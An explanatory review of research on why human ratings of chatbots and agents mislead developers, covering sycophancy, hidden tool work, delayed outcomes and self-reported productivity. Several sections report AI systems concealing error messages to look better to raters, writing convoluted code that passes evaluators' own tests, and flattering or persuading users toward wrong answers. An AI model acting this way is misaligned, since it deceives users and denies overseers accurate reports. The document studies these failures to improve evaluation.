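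One of Shi and colleagues' participants read a reply that praised a user for stopping their medication and found it heart-warming. After seeing a more cautious alternative, the participant wondered whether the user's choice might be wrong and said they felt deceived.

Asking people directly whether something influenced them is unreliable, because they often don't know. *The User-In-Context Framework* notes that people in the early experiments followed social rules with computers while denying that computers deserved it. Stanford University (2026) quotes Dan Jurafsky, senior author of the sycophancy experiments, as saying that users are aware that models flatter them. Flattery still affected the people in those experiments, and users who know that chatbots flatter them may not know how many points the flattery added to a particular rating.

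An experiment can test what sways ratings without relying on raters' insight into themselves. The developer would randomly vary an influence, such as how long the AI takes to answer, and tell a random half of the raters about it before they give their ratings. Suppose the uninformed raters score slow answers 0.33 points higher for thoughtfulness than fast ones, while the informed raters score them only 0.08 higher. Telling raters has removed about three-quarters of the effect, and the developer has good grounds for treating that part as error. The warning needs neutral wording, since "Beware of artificial delays" might lead people to mark slow answers down too far.

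Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered a trial along similar lines, with 800 US adults. Participants answer multiple-choice questions, then see an AI answer that agrees or disagrees with theirs and is either right or wrong. Half learn the correct answer before they rate the AI's answer, the other half afterwards. If only people who don't yet know that an answer is wrong give it extra stars for agreeing with them, the extra stars are a mistake. If people who know it is wrong also give it extra stars, they apparently value the agreement itself.

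A rating can pass this test and still favour behaviour that harms someone else. A user who asked a chatbot about a dispute might learn that it had flattered them, but still keep their five-star rating and decide not to apologise to the other person, who doesn't get to rate the response.

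## Work and errors the rater cannot see

A rater who isn't swayed by flattery and reads every question carefully can still give a bad answer full marks. For example, the chatbot might tell the laptop buyer that it compared prices at six shops, without mentioning that four of the sites failed to load. Or it might list all six shops with links and specifications that the buyer would need an hour and some knowledge of laptops to check.

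In the first case, the buyer can't see the evidence, while in the second, the buyer can see it but lacks the time or skill to use it. A developer could solve the first problem by showing every search the chatbot made, but if the record ran to thousands of lines, few buyers would read it, and the second problem would replace the first. The first problem is common wherever an AI system uses tools. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT users, who rate answers without seeing the web pages that ChatGPT read to write them.

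### What a clean log is worth

Lang and colleagues worked out mathematically what happens when developers train an AI on ratings from people who saw only part of its work. They start with the sequence of states that the work passes through, *s*, such as every command the AI ran and what each one did. *G*(*s*) is the value the rater would give that sequence if they knew all of it. The rater sees only an observation, *o*, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. *B*(*s* | *o*) is the probability the rater gives to each possible sequence after seeing the log. To the rater, the log therefore looks worth

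*V*(*o*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *o*) *G*(*s*),

where the sum runs over everything that might have happened. The rater then compares two logs and prefers the first with probability

P(*o* beats *o*′) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(*V*(*o*) − *V*(*o*′))).

This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with apparent values in place of strengths. The number β, or choice sharpness, sets how reliably the rater picks the log that looks better.

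One of the paper's examples is an AI that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful installation is worth 1, a failure with a visible error message is worth 0, and a concealed failure is worth −0.2 because the user will lose time finding out about it. Successes and concealed failures leave the same clean log, and a rater who sees a clean log is 70% sure that the installation worked. The rater would therefore value the result at (0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × −0.2) = 0.64, even when the installation failed.

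With a sharpness of 2, a rater comparing a concealed failure with a visible one prefers the concealed failure 1 / (1 + e^−1.28) of the time, or about 78%. A rater who could see everything would prefer it 1 / (1 + e^0.4) of the time, or about 40%. Suspicion doesn't help much, because a clean log still looks better than a visible failure to any rater who thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that it means success.

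### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Standard RLHF treats raters' choices as if the raters had seen everything. It therefore scores the AI's behaviour by how good the log looked to them, and training favours whatever behaviour produces the best-looking logs.

Suppose the installation works half the time whatever the AI does, and that the AI can write a detailed log that proves a success. Users dislike reading the log, so a success with a detailed log is worth 0.9 instead of 1.

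| What the AI does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Shows errors, keeps success logs short | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Shows errors, writes detailed success logs | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Hides errors, keeps success logs short | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Hides errors, writes detailed success logs | 0.35 | 0.77 |

The rater's ranking is the exact reverse of the true one, so training would favour the worst of the four.

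Hiding errors is an example of *deceptive inflation*. It makes raters overestimate the AI more than the best behaviour would, so it looks better to them. Writing detailed success logs is *overjustification*, which means giving up real value to keep raters from underestimating the AI. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole of a weekly hour with an adviser proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

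Their main theorem shows that this kind of training can go wrong in only these two ways. It assumes that raters follow the choice formula above, that the same events always produce the same observation, and that the developer has unlimited comparisons to learn from and uses RLHF naively, as if raters saw everything. Under these conditions, if the behaviour that looks best is not truly the best, and the truly best behaviour doesn't look best, then the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

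The reason is simple arithmetic. On average,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation.

A behaviour that is worse than the best one but looks better must therefore increase overestimation or reduce underestimation. From the first row of the table to the last, average overestimation rises from 0 to 0.42 and average underestimation falls from 0.18 to 0. Together these changes add 0.60 to the apparent value, which more than offsets the 0.15 loss in true value.

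"Deceptive" here describes an effect on raters, whether or not the AI intends it. An AI could learn to suppress error messages simply because clean logs earned higher scores. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, which real training never has, and it doesn't estimate how large the problem is in practice. Still, in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small search agents on task success alone, and the agents' use of a forbidden source of answers rose from under 1% to over 99%.

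The theory treats the rater's beliefs as fixed while the AI's behaviour changes. If the AI in the example hides every error, a clean log means success only half the time, so the rater's estimate of 70% is too optimistic. A rater who knew this would value a clean log at 0.4, the behaviour's true value. As Lang and colleagues point out, the gap between apparent and true value disappears for a perfect reasoner who knows precisely how the AI behaves, but such a rater would hardly need to look at the log.

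### What a developer can recover

If the developer knew what raters believed, they could interpret the ratings better. Suppose the developer knows about the 70% and the choice sharpness of 2. From the 78% win rate, the developer can work out that a clean log looks worth 0.64 more than a visible failure. If a visible failure counts as 0, a success as *x* and a concealed failure as *y*, then

0.7*x* + 0.3*y* = 0.64.

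The true values, *x* = 1 and *y* = −0.2, satisfy this equation, but so do *x* = 0.4 and *y* = 1.2, which would make a concealed failure the best result. Collecting more ratings of clean logs would measure the 0.64 more precisely but would not determine which pair is right. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the *ambiguity*.

A log that leaves raters with different beliefs can remove it. Suppose the installer sometimes stops logging halfway, and that raters who see a half-finished log are 40% sure of success and otherwise suspect a concealed failure. They would value it at 0.28, which gives a second equation:

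0.4*x* + 0.6*y* = 0.28.

Only *x* = 1 and *y* = −0.2 satisfy both. The developer doesn't need to know the beliefs exactly. Someone who assumed 75% for the clean log instead of 70% would get about 0.90 for success and −0.13 for a concealed failure, and would still conclude that hiding errors is worse than showing them. The paper proves more generally that where no ambiguity remains, small mistakes about raters' beliefs cause only small mistakes about their values.

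The researchers also tried the method on simulated raters in four versions of the software-installation problem. Ordinary RLHF produced the wrong behaviour in all four, while training that took account of the raters' beliefs produced the right behaviour in three. Ambiguity remained in the fourth. The theory had predicted ambiguity in one of the three successful cases too, so the researchers attributed that success to luck.

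The hard part is finding out what real people believe, because nobody reading a log assigns a probability to every possible sequence of commands. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest that raters instead judge a few broad features, such as whether the program works. This version of the model also covers raters who have all the evidence but can't assess it, such as someone who reads every line of a mathematical proof and is still wrong about whether it is correct.

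Lang and Forré illustrate the idea with an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand. The hand sometimes only hovered between the camera and a ball, but viewers approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. A developer who knew what they believed could count their approval as a vote for grasping. In Lang and Forré's model, the ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs vary enough across observations to distinguish every combination of features that can occur. They propose using AI models to represent these beliefs, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the proposal on people. Liang and colleagues extend the argument to raters who see everything so far but have to guess what will happen next.

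### Evaluators short of time

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on errors that people can't catch in time. The researchers trained small models on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote programs, which counted as correct if they passed all the tests for the problem, 34 on average.

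For question answering, they tried a reward model built for the task and another built from Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated human raters, who had checked each program with two or three simple tests in a pilot study.

Experienced readers and programming students then judged the models' work from before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. The 35 readers had the passage and three minutes per question. The 10 programmers had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups were paid more for correct judgements.

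| Task | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model from Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model built for the task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The programmers spent slightly longer evaluating the programs from after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become lazier. But those programs were more tangled and had fewer separate parts, which made the logic hard to follow and forced evaluators to rely on testing. In one case, the model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The version from before RLHF, also wrong, had passed 58.3% of the full set.

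Later work has weakened the case that ordinary RLHF caused these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) found that the code cut the passages short during training. They estimate that the model lacked the information needed to find the right answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the passage, so training could reward a persuasive argument much more easily than a correct answer. When they reran the original code, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

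The critics then repeated the Arena-vote version with a newer model that could reason before answering, and gave the full passages to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they used the newer model without the full passages, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result also depended on something other than the missing text. They tested only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the human study. They found milder flaws in the programming task, including cut-off descriptions for roughly a third of the problems.

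Wen and colleagues defended their design in a reply published in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique. They argued that many companies also cut long texts to save computing power, and that a reward model without the passage represents a person with no time to read it. That is a reasonable way to study very poorly informed raters, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice. The experiment is better evidence of what happens when training rewards arguments that nobody has checked against the passage. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute how strongly it operates in normal RLHF.

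### Trust in an assistant that is consistently wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether users learn from experience which assistants to believe. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, logic and probability alone, then discussed five of them with an AI instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four discussions, the AI argued for the right answer every time or the wrong answer every time, though some participants in the first two experiments got an AI that was right half the time. In the fifth discussion, the AI always disagreed with the participant.

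Participants learned the correct answer after each discussion in the first experiment but not in the second. In the third, each participant was randomly assigned to one of these conditions, and the last question was one on which they were confident and correct. The table shows how many people adopted the AI's answer in the last discussion.

| Experiment | Correct answers revealed? | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
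|---|---|---|---|
| First (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second (128 people) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third (203 people who chatted) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third (203 people who chatted) | No | 38% | 48% |

When people learned the correct answers, they relied much less on an AI that had misled them. Otherwise, the AI's record made no significant difference to how much they relied on it. Even the 10-point gap in the last row, where the AI that had always been wrong did better, could easily be due to chance.

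People could sometimes spot bad arguments. Among those in the third experiment who never learned the answers, the AI persuaded 81% of the people who disagreed with it in the earlier discussions if it was right, and 48% if it was wrong. But those who resisted a false answer didn't become more suspicious of the next one.

Ratings from the end of the second experiment show how this could affect a satisfaction survey. Asked on a seven-point scale how likely they would be to follow the adviser in real life, participants gave 4.5 to the AI that had been right four times and 3.9 to the one that had been wrong four times, a difference that could be chance. They distinguished the two somewhat better when asked how often the adviser had said something incorrect, giving 3.0 to the first and 4.0 to the second, a difference too large to attribute to chance. However, they also gave 4.0 to the AI that had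 been right half the time. Participants in the first experiment, who knew the answers, separated the three clearly, giving them 3.0, 4.6 and 5.6, from most to least accurate.

Even they couldn't tell why the AI had been wrong. Someone had told it to mislead them, but they thought it about equally likely that it had made honest mistakes. A developer who wants to detect deliberate deception will therefore learn little by asking users whether they noticed any.

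The experiments probably overstate how often people believe false answers in everyday use. The researchers told the AI to be as persuasive as possible, barred participants from looking anything up and chose questions that people got right only about half the time. The first three experiments also included only psychology students. But people often ask chatbots about things they don't know, and nobody reveals the correct answer to them after each reply.

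### Noticing that behaviour has changed

Over a long conversation, a chatbot can gradually become more flattering or less caring, a change known as *behavioural drift*. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, studied how well 246 people judged a chatbot's behaviour after talking to it. Participants read the chatbot's instructions and predicted how strongly it would show six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. They then chatted with it for ten minutes and rated it on the same traits.

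The researchers compared these answers with scores calculated from the model's internal activity, on a scale from −1 to 1. People's ratings after the conversation were further from the scores than their predictions before it. For a helpful assistant, the typical error was 0.57 in the predictions and 0.64 in the later ratings, which the researchers compared with the model's average scores over the chat. For a chatbot told to play roles and express opinions, the typical error rose from 0.63 to 0.69.

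In a second session, some participants saw a chart of the internal scores, either fixed at the start or updated after every message. Participants with either chart had errors 0.36 standard deviations smaller than those without one. Errors were also smaller with the updated chart than with the fixed one, by a similar margin. People without a chart became more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour but did not get better at it.

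The internal scores may not be the right standard. One participant called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible empathy rating, while its internal score averaged −0.38. The replies did read as supportive, so the participant may have judged the conversation correctly and the score may have measured something else. The chart also showed participants the same scores that the researchers used to grade their ratings. Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to form an impression of the whole conversation and couldn't just copy a number, but reading the chart must still have helped.

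In a stronger test, independent readers would rate the transcripts, and researchers would check whether the chart brought users' ratings closer to the readers' ratings. The researchers would also ask users when the behaviour had changed. Participants in this study gave only one overall rating per trait, so anyone who noticed a change halfway through had no way to report it.

### Expert evaluators and checking aids

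Hiring experts helps when the evidence is available but hard to judge. A doctor can recognise a dangerous dose in a chatbot's answer that a lay reader would trust. Expertise doesn't help when the rater can't see the evidence, so the doctor is no more able than the lay reader to tell that the chatbot never ran a search.

Evaluators with some relevant skill may still miss errors even when they can see all the evidence. The programmers in the study by Wen and colleagues had Python experience, had ten minutes and could run the code, but they still accepted almost half of the wrong programs the model wrote after RLHF. The researchers didn't compare evaluators with different levels of skill, so the study can't show how much worse beginners or how much better professional reviewers would have done.

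More thorough checking helps if the extra checks can find failures that the earlier ones missed. Suppose a program fails on 10% of inputs. Three randomly chosen tests would reveal a failure 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³), and 34 tests would do so 97% of the time. But if training has already removed the failures that simple tests reveal, running another 30 simple tests will find very little. The evaluator needs harder tests, or tests written by someone who approaches the problem differently.

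A developer could also show raters the full record in some comparisons. In the installation example, a concealed failure wins most comparisons with a visible one until raters see the full record about 74% of the time. The threshold is this high because raters dislike concealment only slightly when they see it. If they valued a concealed failure at −2 instead of −0.2, about 9% would be enough. Telling raters to penalise concealment heavily could therefore save a lot of checking, provided they follow the instruction.

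In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, revealing the correct answer after each discussion cut the success rate of the consistently wrong AI from 48% to 21%. This aid works only for questions where somebody already knows the answer.

The same experiment tested a simpler change, showing people the AI's answer without any argument. Among participants who never learned the correct answers, a consistently wrong AI persuaded only 16% this way. But people also ignored good advice: when bare answers disagreed with them in the earlier rounds, they accepted 25% of the true ones and 32% of the false ones. Hiding the argument protects raters from persuasive mistakes but also removes explanations that help them recognise a right answer.

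Language models can also help raters check work, for example by breaking a task into smaller parts, writing test cases, criticising an answer or debating it with another model. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had rarely tested these methods on subtle, misleading errors.

Wen and colleagues tested an automatic detector for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. An earlier version had scored 99.3%, on a measure where guessing scores 50%, when used on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. A similar detector did little better than guessing on programs from Wen and colleagues' own model after RLHF. Developers who want to know whether a checking aid will help their raters should therefore test it on errors that people have already missed, as well as on errors planted for the test.

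## Outcomes that appear only after the rating

Even if the chatbot had shown the laptop buyer every search it ran, and the buyer had checked them all, the buyer couldn't have rated how well the laptop would work a month later, because that hadn't happened yet.

If someone buys a laptop on a chatbot's advice and rates the advice immediately, the rating leaves out several things. The battery may fail after a few weeks. The buyer's partner, who shares the laptop, may hate the keyboard. The buyer might have chosen the same laptop without the chatbot, in which case the advice added nothing, however good it was. After a year of asking chatbots what to buy, the buyer may also have become worse at comparing products alone.

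Asking the buyer again later reveals the bad battery, but not what the buyer would have bought without the chatbot. A later survey can also miss slow changes in people's skills, because they may not notice those changes themselves. The buyer's partner knows about the keyboard but isn't surveyed.

### Rating the same chat two days later

Gebreegziabher and colleagues built BITE, a browser extension for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to reach users after they had acted on a chatbot's answer. When a chat falls under one of nine topics, such as shopping, travel or homework, a pop-up prompts the user to rate it. If the user later opens a Gmail message on the same topic that shares enough words with the chat, BITE shows the original exchange with a summary of related activity and prompts the user for new ratings.

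Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and users rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart.

| Quality | Ratings raised | Ratings lowered | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

On all five qualities, most revisions made the chatbot look worse. Only the change in trust was statistically significant, and it was close enough to the threshold that, with five tests, it could easily be chance.

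The p-values also suggest that a few people account for much of the pattern. If the 29 changes in clarity were independent, the chance of all of them going down would be far below 0.068. A p-value of 0.068 makes sense only if the test treated each person, not each chat, as one data point. That would be right, since one person's ratings tend to be similar, but it leaves at most eight data points.

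The email trigger is crude too. BITE counts an email as a match only if more than half of the different words in the email and the chat combined appear in both. A booking confirmation with 60 different words could never match a chat with 300, because even if the chat contained all 60, only 20% of the words would be shared. The method favours emails that are about as long as the chat and repeat most of its words, and even a matching email doesn't prove that the user did anything. About 69% of the recorded conversations concerned homework, so the results provide little evidence about laptops or holidays.

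The study had no comparison group that rated chats again without a related email. Some ratings would probably have fallen anyway, since a rating that starts at 5 cannot rise. The researchers also mention hindsight bias, and one participant said the repeated surveys had made them more aware of how readily the chatbot agreed with them.

In interviews, participants gave more specific reasons for their reassessments. One found a chatbot's itinerary good for narrowing down hotels but unreliable on prices. Another discussed a school project with a chatbot, read several papers, and then raised their ratings. BITE is useful mainly because it shows that developers can collect such reassessments in everyday life, but it is too small to show how inaccurate immediate ratings are.

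### Advice that people follow

A much larger trial asked people directly whether they had acted on the AI's advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK for the government's AI Security Institute. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing a problem with their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. A randomly chosen control group talked to it about hobbies.

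Immediately afterwards, participants answered questions about their mood and well-being. They also rated the advice on qualities such as safety and value, and said whether they intended to follow it. About 95% came back two to three weeks later, answered the well-being questions again and reported what they had done.

By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. People followed it about as often when the stakes were high. Yet the well-being of those who had discussed a problem had improved no more than the hobby group's, and they felt no more strongly that the advice they followed had made them feel better.

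Right after the chat, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than those who had discussed a hobby, but this difference had disappeared by the follow-up. A developer who measured well-being only at the end of the session might have concluded that personal advice from AI made people unhappy, when it had perhaps just reminded them of their problems.

People who followed the advice did improve more than people who didn't. But this was equally true of the hobby group, so the advice may not have been the cause. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better later. The trial also had no group that didn't chat at all, so it's possible that both kinds of conversation helped a little.

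People who said right away that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to report later that they had. Their ratings of its value and safety didn't improve the prediction once their intention was taken into account, though a high opinion of the advice could still matter by making people intend to follow it. Asking "Do you plan to do this?" therefore seems better than asking "Was this valuable?" for predicting whether users will act on an answer, but it doesn't show whether acting on it is a good idea.

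People reported both their intentions and their actions themselves, and they may like to appear consistent. Someone who followed advice to exercise more may also have been about to join a gym anyway.

### Advice that people admire

To find out whether advice changes a decision, researchers need some people to decide without it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) included such a group. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, others discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided alone. The sample of 572 people included the human advisers.

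Participants rated the AI about 0.9 standard deviations above the human advisers for trustworthiness, how convincing its advice was and the quality of that advice. If ratings followed a bell curve, the average AI adviser would score higher than about four in five of the human ones.

But the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A modest effect is still possible, because the £4.60 gap between the AI group and the group without advice has a margin of error of nearly £6 either way. The AI could have reduced donations by as much as £10 or raised them by about £1.

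The AI and human advisers may have had similar effects because they made similar suggestions. When they named an amount, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the human advisers suggested £35.90. But the AI wrote about eight times as many words, and gave reasons and facts about the charity much more often. Participants may have been rating the quality of the explanation.

Because donations didn't change, a rating of "convincing" is a doubtful measure of influence. A developer couldn't have used these ratings to learn whether a chatbot was swaying people's decisions. The unchanged donations don't make the advice bad, since there is no correct amount to give to charity.

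### How people change over weeks of use

Some effects may build up over many conversations, even when the user rates each one highly. Testing for them requires a trial in which the same people return repeatedly.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks, and those who had a chatbot had 12 conversations. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Tailored to you*, studied 992 people who asked for relationship advice on five consecutive days.

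| Trial | What the researchers varied | Questions after each chat | Questions each week, or before and after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | How hard the chatbot tried to form a relationship | Engaging, likeable, helpful? Mood before and after | Attachment to the chatbot, emotional and social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Agreeing, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none | Felt understood, found it helpful, felt better? | Satisfaction with social life, preferred source of advice |
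| Akbulut and colleagues | What the chatbot knew about the user | Useful, competent, close? Likely to take its advice? | Comfort with asking AI and other people for advice |

Kirk and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking version expressed emotions, claimed to have had personal experiences and showed an interest in the user, while the least was cold and formal. After the first chat, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the colder ones rose by 0.19. If both trends had continued, the lead would have disappeared after about 30 sessions.

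The warm chatbots also put people in a better mood, but this advantage faded too. After four weeks, the chatbots had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. People with a warm chatbot had become more attached to it, however, reporting more sadness when conversations ended (by 6 points out of 100) and a stronger wish for AI companionship. The researchers estimate that 23% of participants, across all versions, came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

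A developer who chose between these chatbots by their appeal after one session would have overestimated the lasting appeal of the warm ones almost threefold. Early ratings of helpfulness were usable, though, because the warm and distant versions scored about the same throughout the month. This also fits the later finding that warmth brought no benefit to health. The participants were paid to talk to a chatbot they hadn't chosen, so people who seek out an AI companion may react differently.

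In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used the agreeable chatbot felt more understood after each conversation than those who used the neutral one. They also found the chat more helpful and felt better after it. These ratings didn't fade over the three weeks, and the feeling of being understood grew. But users of the agreeable chatbot reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. They spent as much time with other people as before, so the change seems to have been in how they judged that time.

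The researchers suspect that a chatbot that effortlessly understands people raises the standard by which people judge their friends. In their data, the drop in satisfaction accompanied a smaller gap between how understood people felt by the chatbot and by the people in their lives, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The drop is small, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory. They also chose topics on which agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so everyday conversations may have weaker effects.

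In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles of chatbot without labels and picked one to continue with. The agreeable one was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A side-by-side test that recorded only the choice would have ranked the agreeable chatbot first, even though it left people slightly less happy with their friends.

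Akbulut and colleagues found that participants rated a chatbot as more useful and more competent as the days passed, whether it remembered earlier sessions, knew their answers to a long survey, or knew nothing about them. Ratings rose at about the same rate in all three groups. A company that introduced a memory feature and saw ratings climb over the following week might therefore credit the feature when users were just getting used to the chatbot.

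The first day's answers were also misleading about how willing people would later be to take a chatbot's advice. After one session, people with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice than people with the ordinary one. By the fifth session, the gap had roughly halved for the survey-based personalised version.

After the five days, people who had used the ordinary chatbot or the one with a memory were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Those who had used the survey-based chatbot showed no decline in comfort with friends or experts. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so answering questions about relationships for a week could have contributed to the decline. Most comparisons between the personalised and ordinary chatbots found no difference. The analysis included only people who completed all five sessions.

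### Faster or slower than without AI

When users say that an AI tool saved them time, they are comparing the work they did with work they never did. If a task takes *T*₁ minutes with AI and would have taken *T*₀ without it, the share of time saved is

1 − *T*₁/*T*₀.

The user can measure *T*₁ with a clock but has to guess *T*₀. No follow-up survey can fix this, because *T*₀ never happens.

Researchers can estimate it by randomly deciding which tasks people do with AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced software developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mainly used the code editor Cursor with Claude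 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the study, they thought it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks with AI actually took 19% longer (95% interval 2% to 39%).

If a task needed 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, a developer who knew they had spent 119 minutes and believed AI had saved 20% would have thought the task needed about 149 minutes without AI (119/0.8), which is almost 50% too high. The developers gave the 20% estimate for the study as a whole, not after each task, so poor memory may have added to the error.

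The slowdown is no longer a good guide to how AI tools affect developers' speed. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

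METR considers even these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Leaving out the tasks where AI helps most makes it look less useful, much as a chatbot looks worse when satisfied users don't respond. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but can't say by how much.

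The misjudgement in the first study is still informative because the developers were wrong about whether AI was helping at all. People could similarly overestimate a tool that does help, believing it saves 60% of their time when it saves 20%.

More recent self-reports are very high. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Median answers were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, when respondents were asked how much more valuable their work had become. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. A researcher who builds a chart in one hour instead of three is three times as fast, but gains little if the chart hardly matters.

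Nobody has a randomised comparison for these workers, so the size of any exaggeration is unknown. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier study, reported the smallest gains. METR also examined seven people who claimed, in answer to two or more questions, that their work had become at least ten times as valuable. It could see the public output of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

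### Felt and tested learning

Learning is easier to check, because a student can take a test without AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They let a randomly chosen group use AI. All the students then took a test unaided, and another a week later.

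Students who could use AI scored 63.5% on the first test, compared with 56.3% for the others. A week later the scores were 53.9% and 50.0%. At the end, students who had been allowed AI estimated how much it had changed their scores, and the others estimated how much it would have changed theirs. The first group's estimates were close to the measured effect on average, while the second group's were too high.

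These students judged the effect of AI much more accurately than METR's developers did. They had just taken two tests on the material, which may have given them a better basis for an estimate. They could also recognise the result they were judging, such as not knowing an answer, whereas the developers had to imagine how long a task would have taken without AI.

The average covers students who used AI in different ways. Those who had AI write for them handed in better essays that day than students without AI, but their unaided essays a week later were no better. Only 9% of AI users worked this way, and by choice, so the comparison is weak. Still, judging these students' learning by their first essays would have been misleading.

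Ratings and test scores also moved in the same direction in *A Quasi-experimental Study of Conversational AI-supported Engagement in Large CS Courses* (2025). Students found a learning activity more useful with an AI tool than without it (3.24 compared with 2.72) and scored higher on the test that followed (4.11 compared with 3.72). But these are averages, so they don't show that the students who gave the highest ratings had learned the most. A developer would need that evidence to use one student's rating in place of a test.

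*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI improved immediate performance but harmed later performance without it, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. It also covers an experiment in which software engineers who used AI to learn a new programming library scored 17% lower on a quiz, and another in which people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

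*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar gap with logic puzzles. People did better while using AI than they did alone. Those who had asked for help went on to solve 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, although weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. A learner who rated such a session right away would have seen the puzzles solved but would not yet have tried the next ones alone.

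### People the rating form never reaches

One of BITE's users asked ChatGPT about a workplace policy and confidently emailed the answer to colleagues. A colleague then pointed out that the policy had been repealed. The user could lower their rating of the chat, but the colleagues who had received the wrong information couldn't rate it.

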